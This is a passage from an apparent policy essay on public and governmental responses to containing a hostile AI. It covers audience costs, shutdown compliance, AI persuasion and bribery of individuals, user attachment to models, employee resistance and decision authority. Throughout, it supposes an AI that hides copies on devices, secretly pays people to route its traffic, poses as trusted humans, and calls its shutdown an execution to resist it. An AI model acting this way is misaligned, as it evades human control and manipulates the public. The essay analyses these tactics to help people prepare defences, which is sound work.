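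Such costs are hard to observe in real crises, since leaders who expect to pay them avoid making empty threats. Tomz (2007), in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, therefore ran a survey experiment in which he told 1,127 American adults about a country that invaded its neighbour. In one version, the US president said the United States would stay out. In another, the president threatened to push back the invaders and then did nothing. The neighbour fell in both cases, but disapproval of the president was about 16 percentage points higher after the empty threat.

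If states had promised not to make separate deals with an AI, audience costs, the penalty a public imposes on a leader who breaks a promise, could make leaders harder to bribe. Such a pledge would resemble a promise to stay out of a conflict, and there is some evidence that the public punishes leaders for breaking those. In *Backing Out or Backing In?*, Levy, McKoy and colleagues (2015) found that Americans also disapproved of presidents who made such a promise and then sent troops.

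Later research suggests that the penalty could be small. In *Decomposing Audience Costs*, Kertzer and Brutger (2016) found that part of the effect in experiments like Tomz's came from people who disliked the threat itself, not the failure to carry it out. A pledge against deals contains no threat of force, so only the penalty for inconsistency would apply. In *When Backing Down Is the Right Decision*, Levendusky and Horowitz (2012) found that presidents could reduce the damage by saying that new information had changed their minds. A leader who signed with an AI could easily say the same, and the AI could supply the evidence.

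Historians and case-study researchers are more sceptical still. Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, argued that leaders usually avoid clear commitments, and that the public cares more about whether a policy is good than whether it is consistent. Trachtenberg (2012), in *Audience Costs*, looked at about a dozen crises between great powers and found little sign that audience costs had decided them. This objection is serious because a separate deal with a hostile AI might be popular, and people whose hospital had just regained electricity might not vote against the leader who arranged it.

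The pledge would therefore work best if the AI's offers were unattractive to the public or if voters already saw accepting one as a betrayal. Voters would also have to find out about any deal. Governments could make secret deals harder by publishing a precise definition of a forbidden deal, having legislatures approve it, and requiring officials to report every contact with the AI. In countries without competitive elections, foreign partners would have to rely on people other than voters to punish a leader who broke the pledge. *Autocratic Audience Costs* (Weeks 2008) argued that elites in many authoritarian states can do this, but that check is weak where one person controls the security services.

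### What people would have to do

During a containment effort, people would have to live with outages, stop using services the AI had entered, report suspicious activity and refuse the AI's offers. Outages are the most familiar of these. In April 2025, most of Spain and Portugal lost electricity for many hours, and people mostly remained calm. But they knew that engineers were working to restore the power, whereas people in a deliberate shutdown would know that their own government was keeping it off.

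Governments that restrict communications can also provoke unrest. On 4 September 2025, Nepal blocked 26 social media and messaging platforms that had not registered with the authorities. Young people, already angry about corruption, protested on 8 September, and at least 19 people died that day. The government lifted the ban that night, and the prime minister resigned the next day. Officials in an AI emergency would have a far better reason for a shutdown but fewer ways to explain it, because they would be turning off the networks where most people get their news.

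The pandemic offers the best data on how trust affects cooperation. *Trust and Compliance to Public Health Policies in Times of COVID-19* (Bargain and Aminjonov, 2020) compared phone-based travel data across European regions. After lockdowns began, people in regions with more trust in politicians cut unnecessary trips more than people elsewhere, and the difference grew as rules became stricter.

Trust between citizens may matter more than trust in government. *Pandemic Preparedness and COVID-19* (COVID-19 National Preparedness Collaborators, 2022) compared infections in 177 countries. It estimated that infections worldwide might have been 12.9 per cent lower if every country had at least as much trust in government as Denmark, and 40.3 per cent lower if every country had at least as much trust in other people as Denmark. Both estimates assume that trust itself caused the difference, but other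 strengths of high-trust countries may explain part of it. If the second estimate is roughly right, an AI could do more damage by convincing people that their neighbours were cheating than by discrediting officials.

Cooperation also fades. In *Lockdown Fatigue*, a study of 152 countries up to the end of 2020, Goldstein, Levy Yeyati and Sartorio (2021) found that lockdowns reduced deaths, but that their effect was significantly weaker after four months of strict rules, partly because people had begun to move around more. In *A Worldwide Assessment of Changes in Adherence to COVID-19 Protective Behaviours*, Petherick, Goldszmidt and colleagues (2021) used surveys from 14 countries and found that mask-wearing increased during 2020 while physical distancing declined. People kept up the habit that took little effort but not the one that required more sacrifice. Avoiding a compromised app might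 become a habit, but living without internet access would be closer to distancing.

Leaders can lose public trust quickly. In May 2020, newspapers revealed that Dominic Cummings, the British prime minister's chief adviser, had driven across England during the lockdown. *The Cummings Effect* (Fancourt, Steptoe and Wright, 2020) used 220,755 survey responses to show that confidence in the government then fell in England, with no comparable fall in Scotland or Wales, which had their own governments. People might react similarly if they discovered that officials had kept private connections running during a shutdown, or that their government was secretly talking to the AI.

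Pandemic rules could succeed even if some people disobeyed them, but an effort to eliminate every copy of an AI could fail because of one person who didn't comply. If a billion people had devices that could hide a copy and 99.9 per cent of them followed instructions to wipe them, a million devices would remain unwiped. Governments would therefore need ways to find or disable leftover copies without each owner's cooperation.

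Individuals would find it especially hard to refuse the AI's offers. A state might know that containment would fail without its cooperation, but one person's laptop would make almost no difference, so almost any payment could seem worth taking. Some companies already pay people a few dollars a month to route strangers' internet traffic through their home connections. An AI could make the same offer through a company that looked normal, and many who accepted would never learn that they were helping the AI. Banks and payment firms are better placed than households to spot such schemes. To encourage reporting, a government could offer rewards, as India did for smallpox cases, and promise not to punish people or confiscate their computers, since anyone who feared losing their only computer would have a reason to keep quiet.

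### Persuasion and attachment

The AI would also try to change people's minds. Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI systems with human persuaders in four experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people (*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, 2026). The humans included professional canvassers, world championship debaters and the winners of a persuasion tournament. The AI systems were reliably more persuasive, even when the experts chose their topics, prepared in advance and could win £1,000 bonuses. In the last experiment, AI raised more than three times as much real money for Save the Children as canvassers from a fundraising firm.

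The advantage seems to come mainly from producing a lot of information quickly. When the researchers limited an AI to human speed and message length, coached experts could match it. Governments couldn't impose such limits on a hostile AI, but they could impose them on the platforms it used, for example by slowing down automated accounts. They could also answer it with their own AI systems, but this would help only if people believed those systems, which may be difficult during an AI attack.

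Discussing a charity is very different from deciding to disobey a shutdown order. In a crisis, people would hear competing messages from officials and friends, and many would know that the speaker might be a hostile machine. But the AI might avoid this suspicion by posing as a doctor or a neighbour. It also wouldn't need to persuade a majority, because a few hundred engineers or a small party that held the balance of power in parliament could be enough.

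Some people would sympathize with the AI before it said anything. When OpenAI replaced its model GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, many users complained that they had lost a friend or companion, and the company restored the old model to paying customers within days. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT again in February 2026, saying that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it each day. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, so that share is still hundreds of thousands of people.

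Support for AI rights is broader but conditional. Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds*, surveyed representative samples of Americans. In 2023, one in five thought that some AI systems were already sentient (able to feel), 38 per cent supported legal rights for sentient AI, and 63 per cent supported banning AI smarter than humans. Many people evidently think that such minds could deserve protection but should not be created. An AI that was already running could appeal to the belief that it deserved protection, perhaps by describing its shutdown as an execution, and people who accepted this wouldn't think of themselves as traitors.

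### Citizens and employees as a force of their own

Organised citizens could put pressure on governments well before a crisis. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that warnings of extinction have not produced sustained mobilisation, because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and see no link to their own lives. They wrote before the break-ins of 2026, which may have made the danger easier to picture. Even so, about as many Americans in the AP-NORC poll wanted the government to protect jobs as wanted it to keep AI under human control. A movement built on jobs could support limits on AI companies but oppose a shutdown that put people out of work.

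The people who build AI systems have more direct power. The "Pacing the Frontier" letter appeared in July 2026, and by September several current and former Anthropic employees were warning publicly that AI could kill everyone. Letters and warnings inform governments and voters, but a company can ignore them more easily than it can ignore staff who might leave. In 2018, thousands of Google employees signed a letter against a contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, and some resigned. Google then decided not to renew it.

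Employees won't necessarily side with caution. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and he was back within five days. A government that ordered a company to destroy its most valuable model could meet similar resistance, particularly if staff owned shares or didn't believe the evidence. The government would also need the engineers among them to tell it where copies were running and how the model worked. Companies could agree in advance who has the authority to carry out a shutdown, and give several people the means, so that no single employee could block it.

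### Should governments or publics decide?

The main argument for leaving the decision to governments is that they can act quickly. The agents' attack on Hugging Face lasted three days, less time than almost any country would need to organise a vote. Governments can also deliberate in secret, which is valuable because an AI could read a public debate and prepare for whichever option was winning. In October 1962, President Kennedy and his advisers discussed the Soviet missiles in Cuba for six days before telling the public. Several of them favoured air strikes at first, and the privacy gave them time to reconsider.

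The Cuban missile crisis also shows the danger of secrecy. To settle it, Kennedy privately promised to remove American missiles from Turkey, without telling the Turkish government. The trade may well have prevented a nuclear war, but it was a deal with an opponent at an ally's expense, which is what members of a coalition against an AI would fear from each other. Voters can't object to a deal they don't know about, and leaders might accept terms that protected themselves more than their populations.

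The case for public consent is partly moral, since everyone would have to live with the results, and partly practical. Experience during the pandemic suggests that people cooperate more with governments they trust, and a shutdown that lasted months would depend on that cooperation. Officials who never explained the sacrifice might save a few days at the start but lose far more time later. Still, consent does not guarantee a good decision, because a public deceived by an AI could freely vote for a disastrous bargain.

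Governments could reduce the conflict by asking people about the principles beforehand. The Collective Intelligence Project's *2025 Global Dialogues Index* describes seven rounds of discussion about AI, held every other month, with more than 6,000 people in 70 countries. This pace is far too slow for an emergency but fast enough to learn, in peacetime, how people would want to share the burden of a shutdown or whether they would ever accept a bargain. The organisers use an AI-based system to collect the answers, so a version governments relied on would need protection against tampering.

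During the crisis, a legislature could allow immediate action and review it afterwards. The British Parliament passed the Coronavirus Act in under a week in March 2020, and members of the House of Commons could vote every six months on whether to keep the Act's temporary powers. They had only 90 minutes for debate at the first vote, so the review was weaker than it looked. A shorter limit, perhaps thirty days, would suit a network shutdown better, although the AI would learn from any expiry date how long it had to wait.

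How much consent a decision needs should depend partly on whether governments could reverse it. They can reconnect a network if the shutdown was a mistake, but they may never recover computing power or territory handed to an AI. This suggests letting ministers order a short shutdown on their own but requiring a legislature's approval for any lasting bargain with the AI. The delay might sometimes do serious harm, and the AI would lobby the legislators, but it would have to win over several hundred of them instead of one frightened head of government.
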